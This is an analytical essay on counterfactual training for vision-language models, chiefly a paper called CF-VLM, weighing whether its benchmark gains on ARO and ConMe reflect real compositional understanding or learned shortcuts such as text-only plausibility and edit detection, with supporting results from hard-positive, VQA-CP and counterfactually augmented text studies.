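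A bigger problem is that the last row doesn't match the 54.4 scored by ordinary fine-tuning, although the paper describes both as using only the alignment loss. The 1.8-point difference is larger than what the fine-grained loss contributes. Perhaps the version in this table was also trained on the edited pairs as extra correct matches. If so, the added data alone accounts for over a third of CF-VLM's gain on ConMe, without either of the new losses.

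Removing one type of edit from the training data is a more informative test. Without attribute edits, accuracy on ConMe's attribute questions fell by 2.2 points. The equivalent drops were 2.9 points for objects and 3.3 for relations. So the model mostly learned to detect the kinds of edit it was trained on, though there was some transfer to other kinds. On relation questions, CF-VLM beats ordinary fine-tuning by 5.4 points, and still beats it by 2.1 when trained without relation edits. A similar share of the gain remains for objects and attributes.

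Zhang and colleagues didn't separately remove the edits that change an action together with its outcome, so we don't know whether these edits, which are the most plausibly causal, contribute anything.

Zhang and colleagues' "non-causal baseline" doesn't fill this gap. It trains on original pairs with random negatives, and its scores are identical to those of ordinary fine-tuning. CF-VLM adds more training examples, generated pictures, wrong matches that are hard to reject, and two more losses, any of which might raise the scores. The baseline isn't a matched control, which would use the same losses and just as many generated pictures and rewritten captions, but with edits that don't target what Zhang and colleagues call causal decision points.

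### A puzzling ImageNet score

ImageNet is a standard test in which a model sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Zhang and colleagues report that CLIP with CF-VLM gets 8.8 percent right. Patel and colleagues report 63.3 percent for OpenAI's CLIP of the same size, and between 46 and 61 percent for the fine-tuned versions they tested. Zhang and colleagues present their result as good generalisation because it matches or beats those of the models they compare it with.

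Models that Patel and colleagues trained from scratch score much closer to CF-VLM. Their own method reached 7.3 percent after training on about 2.6 million original pairs and 23.3 percent after training on 8.6 million. The pairs come from the same two web collections that Zhang and colleagues use. At least the CLIP model in the ImageNet test probably did not start from OpenAI's trained weights, even though Zhang and colleagues describe CF-VLM as fine-tuning a pretrained model. If it did, the fine-tuning must have destroyed most of what CLIP had learned.

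If the model started from scratch, we can learn little from the CLIP results about what counterfactual training adds to a capable model, and the untuned CLIP in the first table is the wrong starting point. If the model started from OpenAI's weights, it became better at choosing captions but lost most of its ability to name what is in a photograph.

The ImageNet score also makes the ARO result look strange. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that CLIP models with higher ImageNet accuracy generally do better on its compositional benchmark too. A model with 8.8 percent on ImageNet and 89.4 percent on ARO does not fit that pattern. Many ImageNet categories are narrow, such as individual dog breeds, so a model could fail on them and still recognise a horse. But we should still ask whether a model needs to look at the image to do well on ARO.

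### Choosing captions without looking

Higher scores often don't show causal understanding, because a model can reject some wrong captions without using the image. For example, a caption that says grass is eating a horse is implausible whatever the image shows. Hsieh and colleagues tested whether text alone was enough to choose the right caption, using one model, Vera, that rates how plausible a statement is and another that rates its grammar. They took the caption each model rated higher as its answer and compared the results with 17 versions of CLIP. On nine of ten tasks from existing benchmarks, a text-only model beat every version of CLIP.

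The table shows Vera's accuracy on the five tasks that Zhang and colleagues also use.

| Task | Best of 17 CLIP models | Vera, text only | CLIP with CF-VLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, relation | 53.9 | 61.7 | 88.4 |
| ARO, attribution | 63.4 | 82.6 | 90.3 |
| VL-CheckList, object | 87.9 | 82.5 | 87.6 |
| VL-CheckList, attribute | 70.4 | 74.0 | 88.4 |
| VL-CheckList, relation | 77.0 | 85.7 | 89.3 |

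Vera averages 72.2 percent on the two ARO tasks without using the images, slightly more than CLIP after ordinary fine-tuning. On VL-CheckList it averages 80.7 percent, six points more than the fine-tuned CLIP.

A matching model can also favour natural-sounding captions by adding a bonus to their similarity scores. Each item compares two captions for one picture, so the bonus directly affects which caption scores higher. CF-VLM's scenario loss encourages such a bonus because it favours original pairs over edited ones, whose captions are sometimes bizarre.

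Text-only guessing could explain most of CF-VLM's score on attribution in ARO and relations in VL-CheckList. It explains the 88.4 percent on ARO's relation task much less well, since Vera scores only 61.7 percent there. A false caption in that task can still be plausible, such as "the tree is behind the dog" when the dog is behind the tree. But Vera never trained on captions of this kind, and a model that did might learn clues in the wording that Vera misses. Running CF-VLM on ARO with a blank picture in place of each photograph would be a simple test. A score near 50 percent would rule out text-only guessing, but Zhang and colleagues report no such test.

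### What happens when the giveaways are gone

Hsieh and colleagues built SugarCrepe to remove these cues. They had ChatGPT write false captions that were fluent and sensible, and people removed any that happened to be true of the picture. Next, they calculated two gaps for each item:

g₁ = Vera(true caption) − Vera(false caption)

g₂ = Grammar(true caption) − Grammar(false caption)

They sorted the items into a grid by these two numbers and kept equal numbers from opposite cells. Each item whose true caption sounded better was now balanced by one whose false caption sounded better by a similar amount. Vera and the grammar model fell to about 50 percent accuracy on the remaining 7,512 items.

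They then tested whether training on hard negatives still looked as effective. For a fair comparison, they also made a benchmark in the older style from the same photographs and true captions. Each row below covers one type of false caption. The first score is for CLIP after ordinary fine-tuning, and the second is for CLIP after fine-tuning on that type of false caption.

| False captions made by | Older style | SugarCrepe |
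|---|---|---|
| Replacing a word | 77.1 → 94.5 | 84.8 → 88.3 |
| Swapping two words | 68.8 → 94.5 | 70.8 → 76.2 |

A gain of 26 points on swaps in the older style of benchmark shrinks to 5 on SugarCrepe. Harder items don't seem to explain this, since the ordinarily fine-tuned model scored slightly higher on SugarCrepe than on the older style. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the training had mostly taught models to spot artefacts in the false captions. I find this convincing for swaps, because people score 99.5 percent on SugarCrepe's swaps and models still had plenty of room to improve.

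This concern applies especially to CF-VLM's ARO score, because ARO's false captions are made by the older method of swapping words. CF-VLM's edited captions come from a language model instead, so it may have learned fewer of ARO's specific artefacts. But its gains follow the same pattern, with an improvement over ordinary fine-tuning of 18 points on ARO and 5 on ConMe.

ConMe addresses another weakness. SugarCrepe's false captions sound sensible on their own, but ChatGPT wrote them without access to the pictures, and they can be absurd in context. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the picture shows a teddy bear next to some boxes in a room, and the false caption puts a big car next to the boxes. A model that recognises an indoor scene can reject the car without identifying the bear. GPT-4V had access to the photographs when it wrote ConMe's wrong answers, so they usually describe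 things that might be there. The seven models that Huang and colleagues tested averaged 88.6 percent on SugarCrepe and 65.3 percent on ConMe. Some of that drop comes from filtering out items that were easy for four of those models, but GPT-4V, which the filter did not target, also fell from 91.2 to 80.1 percent.

### An earlier episode in visual question answering

A similar problem had appeared a few years earlier in models that answered questions about pictures, which relied heavily on the usual answer to each type of question. To expose this, researchers built the VQA-CP benchmark by dividing existing questions so that the usual answers differed between training and testing. Researchers then tried several methods to make models focus on the right part of the picture, such as training them with maps of where people had looked. Scores on VQA-CP improved substantially.

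Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, replaced the human cues with random, irrelevant ones, and scores improved about as much as with the human cues. They concluded that the extra training signal had worked as regularisation, which kept the models from fitting the usual answers too closely, and had not taught them where to look. A simpler form of regularisation with no cues came close to the best published results.

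*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) points out that the supposedly relevant cues were often bad. In one dataset, a common way of matching cues to objects marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, when only 2.6 were. Many test questions were also impossible to answer from the right evidence, because the visual information given to the model did not contain it. So good cues may help after all. But better scores alone still don't show that a model is using the picture better, because that inference failed when it was tested with a control.

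The same control would work for CF-VLM. Researchers could replace the picture of the green apple with one in which the apple is still red but the tablecloth has changed colour, and still train the model to score it low with "a red apple", even though the caption remains true. If ConMe scores rose by nearly as much as before, the choice of what to edit could not be the main reason for the gain.

VQA-CP also shows that methods can be designed for a particular test. Researchers knew how its test answers differed from its training answers, and *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) reports that almost all the published methods were built to handle that particular difference. The paper calls this an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

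CF-VLM is open to a milder version of this criticism. Its edits to objects, attributes and relations match the benchmarks' categories. Zhang and colleagues also tuned the loss weights and margins to maximize average performance on ARO and ConMe, two of the three benchmarks they report. I doubt this accounts for an 18-point gain, but it could easily account for some of the one-point differences between losses.

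### Gains that guessing cannot explain

Defenders of this kind of training can reasonably reply that models also improve on benchmarks built to resist text-only guessing. When Patel and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP, ordinary fine-tuning gave 74.7 percent on SugarCrepe, NegCLIP gave 80.6, and their TripletCLIP gave 82.5. Vera scored 50 percent, so plausibility can't produce these gains. On this view, the ConMe results are the ones that count, even though they look modest beside the ARO results, because ConMe is a difficult test.

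Winoground is stricter still. Each of its 400 items has two pictures and two captions made of the same words in a different order. To get an item fully right, a model must choose the right caption for each picture and the right picture for each caption. A model that prefers one caption regardless of the picture always fails. A model that scored the four pairings at random would get an item fully right one time in six, the chance that both correct pairings outscore both wrong ones.

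On Winoground, Peleg and colleagues report 8.7 percent for OpenAI's CLIP, 8.0 for NegCLIP and 8.2 for TripletCLIP, so the gains on SugarCrepe do not carry over. Their own method, which uses only real photographs, scores between 9.2 and 10.7, an improvement of at most eight items and still below chance. Winoground is perhaps too strict to settle the question, because some of its items depend on small or blurry objects that a model may fail to detect. Still, we should expect higher scores if the training had taught CLIP in general how words combine to describe a scene.

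Zhang and colleagues did not test CF-VLM on SugarCrepe or Winoground, so ConMe is the best evidence for it. I put most weight on Qwen-VL's rise from 82.6 to 87.6 percent on ConMe. Qwen-VL was already competent, so the doubts about CLIP's starting point do not apply. ConMe's wrong answers fit the pictures, and Qwen-VL was not one of the models used to filter the questions. Qwen-VL probably did become better at telling which of two similar statements is true of a picture, which is a gain in sensitivity. The cause of the gain is less certain because all the ablations used CLIP.

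To call this causal understanding, we would have to mean only that the model registers which details make a statement true or false.

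## Do trained models respond only to edits that change the meaning?

A model that has learned which details make a caption true should also not respond to edits that leave it true. The usual compositional benchmarks don't test this, because all their altered captions are false. In 2024, Kamath and colleagues tested it on CLIP and seven fine-tuned versions by adding altered captions that still match the picture.

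### Brown grass, blue grass, chestnut grass

Kamath and colleagues started from items in VL-CheckList and ARO, two of the three compositional benchmarks used to evaluate CF-VLM. Each item already had a picture, its original caption and a hard negative, which is an altered caption that is false. Kamath and colleagues added a hard positive, an altered caption that is still true, to each item. This gave 112,382 altered captions, half of each kind.

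There are two kinds of item. In replacement items, a synonym replaces one word or phrase, such as "near" for "next to" or "crimson" for "red". The researchers wrote the synonyms by hand for 14 relations and 24 attributes. In swap items, two phrases trade places. For example, ARO's caption "the crouched cat and the open door" becomes "the open door and the crouched cat", which is still true.

Let T be the original caption of image I, T_n the hard negative and T_p the hard positive. *Augmented accuracy* is the share of items on which both true captions beat the false one:

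S(I, T) > S(I, T_n) and S(I, T_p) > S(I, T_n)

*Brittleness* is the share on which the false caption lands between the two true ones:

S(I, T) > S(I, T_n) > S(I, T_p) or S(I, T_p) > S(I, T_n) > S(I, T)

Three scores have six possible orders, and each definition fits two of them, so random scores would give 33.3 percent on both measures. Neither measure requires the two true captions to score the same, which is sensible because one may describe the picture slightly better.

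For the picture of brown grass, plain CLIP ranked "chestnut grass" first, "blue grass" second and "brown grass" last, and the version fine-tuned on hard negatives reversed that order. Both count as brittle because they ranked the wrong caption, "blue grass", above one of the correct ones. A benchmark without the chestnut caption would mark plain CLIP wrong and the fine-tuned model right. A third model, which Kamath and colleagues trained on both hard negatives and hard positives, passed, with scores of 0.241 for chestnut, 0.240 for brown and 0.231 for blue.

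People find the task easy. Two annotators ranked the captions for 100 items of each kind, and both were right on 97 percent of the replacements and all of the swaps. The errors came from faulty items.

### What synonyms do to the scores

The table gives results for replacement items, in percent. The two middle columns split brittleness by direction. Original accuracy minus augmented accuracy is the share of items on which only the original caption beats the false one. The rest of the brittleness comes from items on which only the synonym beats it.

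| Model | Original accuracy | Augmented accuracy | Only the original beats the false caption | Only the synonym beats it | Brittleness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6 | 46.8 | 14.9 | 8.3 | 23.2 |
| NegCLIP | 68.6 | 52.1 | 16.6 | 4.9 | 21.5 |
| SVLC | 76.6 | 44.5 | 32.1 | 7.8 | 39.9 |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6 | 48.9 | 38.7 | 1.4 | 40.1 |
| Kamath and colleagues, hard negatives only | 73.9 | 55.7 | 18.2 | 2.8 | 21.0 |
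| Kamath and colleagues, both kinds | 69.0 | 58.0 | 11.0 | 5.9 | 16.9 |

SVLC and DAC-LLM are versions of CLIP that other researchers fine-tuned on hard negatives. DAC-LLM's training also included detailed captions from a language model. It beats plain CLIP by 26 points on original accuracy but by only 2 on augmented accuracy, the stricter test. Five of the seven fine-tuned versions still beat plain CLIP on augmented accuracy for replacements.

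Plain CLIP makes a fair number of mistakes in both directions, as we would expect if small differences between its scores were partly noise. In almost all of DAC-LLM's mistakes, it scores the original caption highest and the synonym lowest. Its average scores follow the same order, falling from 0.160 for original captions to 0.134 for false ones and 0.131 for synonyms. An edit that keeps the meaning therefore lowers the average score slightly more than one that makes the caption false.

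Fine-tuning on hard negatives increased brittleness in 10 of 14 cases across seven models and two kinds of item, and some of the increases were tiny. Kamath and colleagues' conclusion that it makes models oversensitive in almost all cases is therefore a little too strong. On replacements, only the SVLC and DAC models show large increases, and NegCLIP is less brittle than plain CLIP.

Odd synonyms alone don't seem to explain the drop in scores. Colours make up about four fifths of the attribute items and produce strange captions such as "ivory toilet" and "ebony socks", and not every white toilet is ivory. But the annotators had little trouble with these captions, and plain CLIP was tested on the same ones. DAC-LLM also loses 36.6 points on relations when hard positives count, compared with 41.9 on attributes, even though many of the relation synonyms are ordinary words.

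### Why spotting an edit is enough

Kamath and colleagues attribute this to training on hard negatives, in which every altered caption is wrong. The loss rewards the model for scoring any altered caption lower, and no example penalises it for doing so when the change is harmless. The model can therefore succeed by checking only that a caption roughly fits the picture and reads like an original, so "chestnut grass" gets a low score for the same reason as "blue grass". The photograph bonus in CF-VLM is the image counterpart of this effect, since every edited picture there is a wrong match.

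A matching model scores each caption separately, though, without the original beside it, so it can detect only wording that is unusual for a caption, not the edit itself. This helps explain why the evidence for edit detection is much weaker on swap items. "The open door and the crouched cat" reads as naturally as the original, so there is little to detect. DAC-LLM's brittleness on swaps is 21.6 percent, almost the same as plain CLIP's 21.7, and its mistakes are evenly split between the two directions.

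Kamath and colleagues also argue that oversensitivity transfers from one kind of edit to the other, which would be expected if models learn to detect edits in general. Their figures support this only weakly. Models trained on replacements averaged 23.2 percent brittleness on swaps, 1.5 points more than plain CLIP. But models trained on swaps averaged 20.7 percent on replacements, less than plain CLIP's 23.2 percent. The one-sided errors on replacements are much better evidence for the explanation than the transfer.

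### Training on both kinds of caption

If the problem is that training never includes harmless edits, the obvious remedy is to add some. Kamath and colleagues used the language model Llama 2 to rewrite 591,753 captions without changing their meaning, then fine-tuned CLIP on the rewrites, the originals and hard negatives. Augmented accuracy on replacements was 58.0 percent, up from 46.8 percent for plain CLIP.

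A model trained on the same photographs with hard negatives alone reached 55.7 percent, so most of that gain did not come from the hard positives. Adding them raised the figure by 2.3 points but lowered original accuracy by 4.9 points. Their clearer benefit was to reduce one-sided mistakes from 18.2 to 11.0 percent. Training on hard positives without hard negatives works badly, giving an augmented accuracy of 49.8 percent, because the model can then learn that edits never matter.

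The remedy also has to cover each kind of edit separately. A model trained on both true and false replacements had a brittleness of 17.8 percent on replacements but 26.5 percent on swaps, which is higher than plain CLIP's. A model trained only on swaps reached an augmented accuracy of 51.6 percent on replacements, compared with 59.0 percent for the model trained on replacements. If these models had learned to recognise when two captions mean the same thing, they should not have needed separate training on word order.

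Loose paraphrases seem to be a poor substitute for hard positives. Adding such paraphrases to SVLC's training left its augmented accuracy on replacements at about 45 percent and lowered it on swaps from 61.6 to 45.4 percent. Kamath and colleagues suspect that the paraphrases differ too much from the original captions to teach a model which small changes are harmless.

### Freer rewording and newer matching models

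Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with more natural rewording in *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset*. They had a language model write a second true caption for each of 4,757 SugarCrepe items, and two experts checked the results. In one item, "A tractor and two boats beside the water" becomes "Couple of boats and a tractor located next to the water". The false caption uses nearly the same words as the original but puts the tractor and boats far from the water. As with augmented accuracy, to pass an item a model must score both true captions above the false one. People score between 97 and 100 percent on the five parts of the benchmark.

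NegCLIP, which was trained on hard negatives, does better here than one might expect, beating plain CLIP on four of the five parts. The exception is replaced relations, where it scores four points above CLIP on SugarCrepe but four points below once the reworded caption counts. Part of its success may come from having trained on captions from COCO, the photo collection behind SugarCrepe.

Peleg and colleagues tested more models in 2025, including their own method, CLIC, which joins two real photographs. The table shows accuracy, in percent, on SugarCrepe and on its stricter version, SugarCrepe++.

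| Model | Replaced words: SugarCrepe | Replaced words: SugarCrepe++ | Swapped words: SugarCrepe | Swapped words: SugarCrepe++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 80.0 | 69.5 | 62.7 | 45.7 |
| NegCLIP | 85.4 | 70.5 | 76.5 | 56.4 |
| TripletCLIP | 88.0 | 73.5 | 69.6 | 43.4 |
| DAC-LLM | 89.4 | 53.7 | 74.6 | 32.2 |
| CLIP with CLIC | 84.8 | 76.0 | 72.6 | 61.5 |
| CLIPS, a larger and newer model | 88.0 | 79.3 | 79.6 | 60.6 |
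| CLIPS with CLIC | 91.1 | 84.9 | 84.5 | 75.1 |

DAC-LLM again does very well until the score also depends on a reworded true caption, and then it falls below plain CLIP. It is at chance on swapped words, although it handled the reordered captions in the test by Kamath and colleagues. The second true caption in SugarCrepe++ usually changes the words as well as their order, so these results fit the idea that DAC-LLM gives lower scores to unfamiliar wording.

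CLIC shows that a model can improve on both tests. Each joined picture has four true captions, one of which only reverses the order of two sentences, and one false caption, the hard negative. The loss compares every true caption with the false one, so a model can't satisfy it by favouring a single familiar wording. When Peleg and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time, the hard negative raised scores on SugarCrepe but not on SugarCrepe++. Adding the extra true captions and a loss that pulls the reordered captions towards each other then raised SugarCrepe++ scores significantly and lowered SugarCrepe scores slightly. This is good evidence that sensitivity and selectivity need separate training signals.

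Oversensitivity has therefore decreased in the best matching models, but it hasn't disappeared. Even CLIPS with CLIC fails on a quarter of the swapped items, and almost 10 percentage points of that failure rate come from adding the second true caption.

Part of the problem exists before any training on edits. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) reports that changing punctuation or capitalisation can disturb search results far more than such trivial edits should, and that newer text encoders reduce the problem but do not remove it. Untuned models can still distinguish harmless edits from changes of meaning to some extent. In *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models*, Lee (2025) found that harmless rewording moved one CLIP model's similarity scores by 0.008 on average, while changing an object, colour or number lowered them by 0.024. However, many of the harmless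 edits were very mild, such as putting "a photo of" in front of the caption. When Lee reworded the caption before changing its meaning, the share of cases in which the original caption scored higher than the altered one fell from 87 to 75 percent.

Researchers still don't routinely test for selectivity. *CompoSET* (2026) introduces carefully reviewed pairs of pictures and captions that differ in one element, but that element always changes the meaning, so a high score shows only sensitivity. *RePair* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does train on hard positives, in pictures as well as text. It takes a picture that CLIP wrongly returned for a search and corrects the detail that made it wrong. The edited picture is then the right match and the original is the wrong one, so a model can't reliably lower its loss by scoring edited pictures lower. But *RePair* measures success by how often a search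 returns the right item, which doesn't show whether the model ignores edits that leave the meaning unchanged.

### Models that write answers

The tests with hard positives cover matching models, and the evidence for models that write answers is more indirect. Chodavarapu (2026), in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned three such models on questions with one right option and two hard negatives. One model, LLaVA-NeXT, improved from 62.8 to 85.9 percent on spatial questions from an independent benchmark. About two thirds of the gain appeared even for relation words that had been only wrong options in training. A model that had learned just to reject those words would have got worse, so edit detection can't explain this result.

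The same experiments also show a lack of selectivity. How much the models seemed to have learned depended strongly on the order of the answer options, which doesn't affect which option is right. With the options in the benchmark's own order, a second model, LLaVA-1.5, appeared to gain twice as much as it did on average over both orders, and a third, Idefics2, appeared to gain nothing. The training also made LLaVA-1.5 more likely to answer "yes" when asked whether an object is present, which is the opposite of giving lower scores to anything unfamiliar.

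*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) comes closer to testing selectivity on images. The models judged how persuasive an image was and gave reasons. The researchers then edited the content those reasons referred to, and made irrelevant and random edits as controls. The sensitivity score, which is how often the judgment moved in the expected direction, averaged 66.7 percent for relevant edits, 49.1 percent for visible but irrelevant ones and 46.1 percent for random ones. Random changes in judgment would score about 50 percent, so the models did respond to the relevant content, though not reliably.

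Fine-tuning can make a model depend on exact wording even without hard negatives. *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026) tests models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered one model's success rate by 19 points and another's by 56. In a search for small rewordings that affect performance, 44 percent of the candidates significantly changed performance on tasks from the fine-tuning data, compared with 5 percent on other tasks. Memorised phrasing is the likely cause, although if a model seldom succeeds at the other tasks, its success rate there also has less room to fall.

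Counterfactual training for these models could include picture edits that leave the right answer unchanged, but these are harder to make than synonyms. *VICO* (2026) gives the example of a street lamp to the left of a sculpture. When an image generator remade the scene, it produced several lamps and several sculpture-like objects, so the right answer was no longer clear. VICO's method edits only the regions away from the objects in the question, so that the original answer still holds. Training a model to keep its answer across such edits would be the visual equivalent of training on hard positives.

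### The test CF-VLM still needs

Zhang and colleagues' June 2025 paper reports no selectivity test. It does not score models on reworded captions that are still true, or on pictures with a harmless edit. The closest result is a comparison of training data. CLIP scored 56.8 percent on ConMe after training on 10,000 pictures that had only been cropped, flipped or colour-shifted, with their captions unchanged, and 58.9 percent after training on the same number of CF-VLM's edited pairs. This suggests that the choice of edits makes a difference of about two points on ConMe, but that benchmark measures only sensitivity.

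CF-VLM's high scores on other benchmarks don't show whether it responds only to edits that change the meaning, either. Its CLIP model scores 88.4 percent on VL-CheckList, but DAC-LLM scored 87.6 percent on replacement items from the same benchmark and fell below 50 percent once synonyms counted. CF-VLM may well do better, since it also learns from edited pictures. But its losses are defined so that an edited caption appears only in pairs whose scores the scenario loss pushes down, so the model could also lower its loss by giving edited captions low scores. TripletCLIP's training, by contrast, rewards matching each edited caption with its own picture, and the model does at least beat plain CLIP on the replaced words in SugarCrepe++.

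The text half of the missing test would take little work. Kamath and colleagues have released their hard positives, which are captions for pictures from two benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues have already run CF-VLM on, so the model would only have to score one more caption per picture.

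## What can edited pairs teach a model in principle?

Benchmarks show what particular models learned from particular data. We can use theory to work out what a perfect learner would learn from edited pairs, which sets an upper limit on how much causal understanding counterfactual training can give. Most of the relevant theory concerns text classifiers, because researchers were editing training texts before they could easily edit pictures.

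### A film review with two signals and a shortcut

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, describe the experiment that started this line of work. People changed film reviews as little as possible to turn positive reviews negative and negative reviews positive. A simple classifier trained on the original reviews treated "horror" as one of the most negative words and "romance" as one of the most positive, though both only name genres. A rewritten horror review still contains the word "horror" but has the opposite verdict, and a classifier trained on both versions gave such words little weight.

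The linear model in Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, shows why. Suppose each review has a label y, which is 1 if the verdict is favourable and −1 if it isn't. It also has three features: x₁ measures how kind the review is about the acting, x₂ how kind it is about the plot, and x₃ whether the film is closer to romance (high) or horror (low). Each feature is the label times a fixed number, plus random noise with a variance of 1:

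x₁ = 0.6y + noise, x₂ = 0.8y + noise, x₃ = 1.0y + noise

Genre is the best predictor in this dataset, but it is a shortcut, because another website's readers might love horror. The classifier computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ and predicts a favourable verdict if the total is positive. Least squares gives weights of 0.20, 0.27 and 0.33, so genre (x₃) counts most.

If we add an edited version of every review, with the remarks about acting and plot reversed, the label flipped and the genre unchanged, every value of x₃ occurs once with each label. Genre then no longer predicts the label, and its weight falls to zero. In this favourable case, nobody needs to have identified genre as a shortcut, because the same argument applies to everything the edit left unchanged.

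The table gives the weights and the resulting accuracy, in percent, when genre predicts the verdict as it did in the original data, when genre is unrelated to the verdict, and when the relationship reverses.

| Training data | Weights (acting, plot, genre) | Genre predicts as before | Genre unrelated | Genre reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 0.20, 0.27, 0.33 | 92 | 76 | 50 |
| Edits change acting and plot | 0.30, 0.40, 0 | 84 | 84 | 84 |
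| Edits change acting only | 0.44, 0, 0 | 73 | 73 | 73 |
| Half the edits change acting, half plot | 0.24, 0.27, −0.09 | 77 | 83 | 89 |

The third row shows the problem that Joshi and He identified. If editors rewrite only the remarks about acting, the plot stays the same while the label flips, so the classifier gives plot, like genre, no weight. Where genre is unrelated to the verdict, this classifier does worse than one trained without edits.

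Joshi and He derive a general condition for when partial edits do worse than none. In this example, they do worse when the square of the edited feature's number, which is 0.36 for acting and 0.64 for plot, falls below a threshold. Joshi and He put the threshold at 0.767, which somewhat overstates the danger of partial edits because their proof leaves out the covariance between the edited and unedited features. Including it lowers the threshold to 0.5. Editing only the plot should therefore beat having no edits, and it does, with 79 percent accuracy against 76.

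The last row is more relevant to CF-VLM, which changes one element at a time but varies which one. In the linear model, this works almost as well as changing everything at once, but leaving a relevant feature out of the edits altogether hurts performance.

### What happened with real edits

Joshi and He tested this on a task in which a language model, RoBERTa, decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. An editor can turn an implied sentence into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two children" to "three children". Joshi and He sorted such edits by type and trained the model on one type at a time, always with 700 original examples and their 700 edited versions. The table shows accuracy, in percent, on three types of test edit.

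| Training data | Replaced words | Inserted words | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 unedited examples | 75.2 | 74.9 | 69.3 |
| Edits that replace words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 66.0 |
| Edits that insert words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 55.0 |
| Edits that replace phrases | 77.1 | 76.4 | 66.8 |

Models trained on inserted words did very well on inserted words and much worse than the baseline on the other two types of edit. This result held up when Joshi and He drew different training samples. Training on replaced words had also appeared to hurt performance on inserted words, but that result did not hold up. Training on replaced phrases, a broader kind of edit, transferred better. On a second task, answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, training on replaced words helped with every type of test edit.

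The harm also depends on the mix of data. When edits made up only a tenth of 7,000 training examples, the model trained on insertions scored 77.3 percent on negation, the same as the baseline. The ordinary examples presumably kept the other features useful. CF-VLM is further from this safe mix, since it makes four edited pictures for every original. But it uses several kinds of edit, and leaving out one kind lowered its score on the matching questions by only two or three points.

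Adding more types of edit while keeping the total number of examples fixed raised accuracy on a broader collection of texts. Adding more edits of the usual types soon stopped helping, and beyond about 2,000 examples, unedited data worked better. RoBERTa scored 70.0 percent when trained on edited pairs and 73.8 percent when trained on the same number of unedited examples. BERT, an older model, scored about the same either way. A capable model may already use most of the features that editors think of changing.

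Editing habits can also add shortcuts. People often make a sentence contradict another by inserting "not", so negation words predicted contradiction even more strongly in the edited data than in the original data. Training on edited pairs lowered accuracy from 63.3 to 55.7 percent on sentences that contain a negation word but are not contradictions.

### Blurred features and edited shortcuts

Kaushik and colleagues explain how measurement error can lead a model to use a shortcut when a better feature is available. Suppose x₁ causes the label, and x₂ has no effect on it but shares a hidden cause with x₁. If the classifier measures x₁ perfectly, least squares gives x₂ no weight, even without edits. If it measures x₁ with some error, x₂ becomes useful because it provides more information about the true value of x₁. With every effect and variance in their model set to 1, including the variance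 of the error, the weights are 0.6 for x₁ and 0.2 for x₂.

This fits the example of the three-legged bird rather well. A model that represents the legs only vaguely will usually do better by inferring their number from the species. That doesn't work on edited pairs, because the species stays the same while the answer changes. But the argument doesn't imply that training on these pairs makes the model represent the legs more clearly.

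Kaushik and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real text. They took film reviews in which people had marked the words that were evidence for the label, replaced those words with random ones, and retrained a classifier. Its accuracy fell by about 11 points on film reviews and by 28.7 points on Yelp reviews of businesses. When they replaced all the other words instead, accuracy fell by about 10 points on film reviews but rose by 1.5 on Yelp. So the marked words seem to be the ones that matter across settings. The evidence from sentence pairs was less clear, because replacing the unmarked words also lowered accuracy on new data, though by much less than replacing the marked ones. Kaushik and colleagues call their analysis speculative and acknowledge the gap between real text and a few simple variables.

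Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, analyse the opposite kind of edit, which changes the shortcut and keeps the label. Their main example is a model that diagnoses patients from doctors' notes. Because certain doctors see certain patients, the model may learn to recognise a doctor's writing style. They generate versions of each note as other doctors might have written it. If these versions are accurate, style no longer predicts the diagnosis in the new data, and the classifier that performs best on that data also has the highest worst-case accuracy across possible changes in the link between doctor and diagnosis.

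They also bound the error when the generated versions are inaccurate. The bound grows with the average distance between the generated notes and the notes the other doctors would have written, so poor edits weaken the guarantee. To generate good edits, they need records of whatever influences both the choice of doctor and the content of the note. On restaurant reviews with a planted shortcut, their method raised accuracy from 64 to 75 percent, while simply asking a language model for more examples lowered it to 62.

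These edits closely resemble hard positives, and in principle they teach selectivity directly. Edits that change the label can teach it too, but only for features the editor leaves unchanged, which never include the signs of editing themselves. This does little harm in the film reviews, because editors turned positive reviews negative and negative reviews positive, so being edited didn't predict the label. CF-VLM's losses lack that symmetry, so a model can satisfy them by detecting edits.

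### Good decisions under intervention require a causal model

Everything so far concerns which features a classifier should use. A classifier with ideal weights for acting and plot can have excellent sensitivity and selectivity without representing why films turn out badly. To argue that edited pairs teach causal reasoning, we need to link answering correctly after an intervention to representing what causes what.

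*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves such a link. In the paper, an agent is anything that uses information to make a decision and receives a payoff, so a classifier counts. A causal model of the world specifies which variables directly affect which others, and the probability of each variable given its direct causes. An intervention forces a variable to a value or transforms the value it would have had, and a mixture applies one of several interventions at random with known probabilities. Regret is the difference between the best possible expected payoff and the agent's expected payoff.

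Suppose the agent's regret is at most δ under every mixture of interventions on the variables in the world. Then for almost all tasks that meet two further conditions, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that influences the payoff. Each probability in the reconstruction satisfies

|P′(v | causes of v) − P(v | causes of v)| ≤ γ(δ)

where P is the true probability, P′ is the reconstructed one, and γ(δ) is zero for a perfect agent and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. Weak causal links may be missing from the reconstruction unless the agent is perfect.

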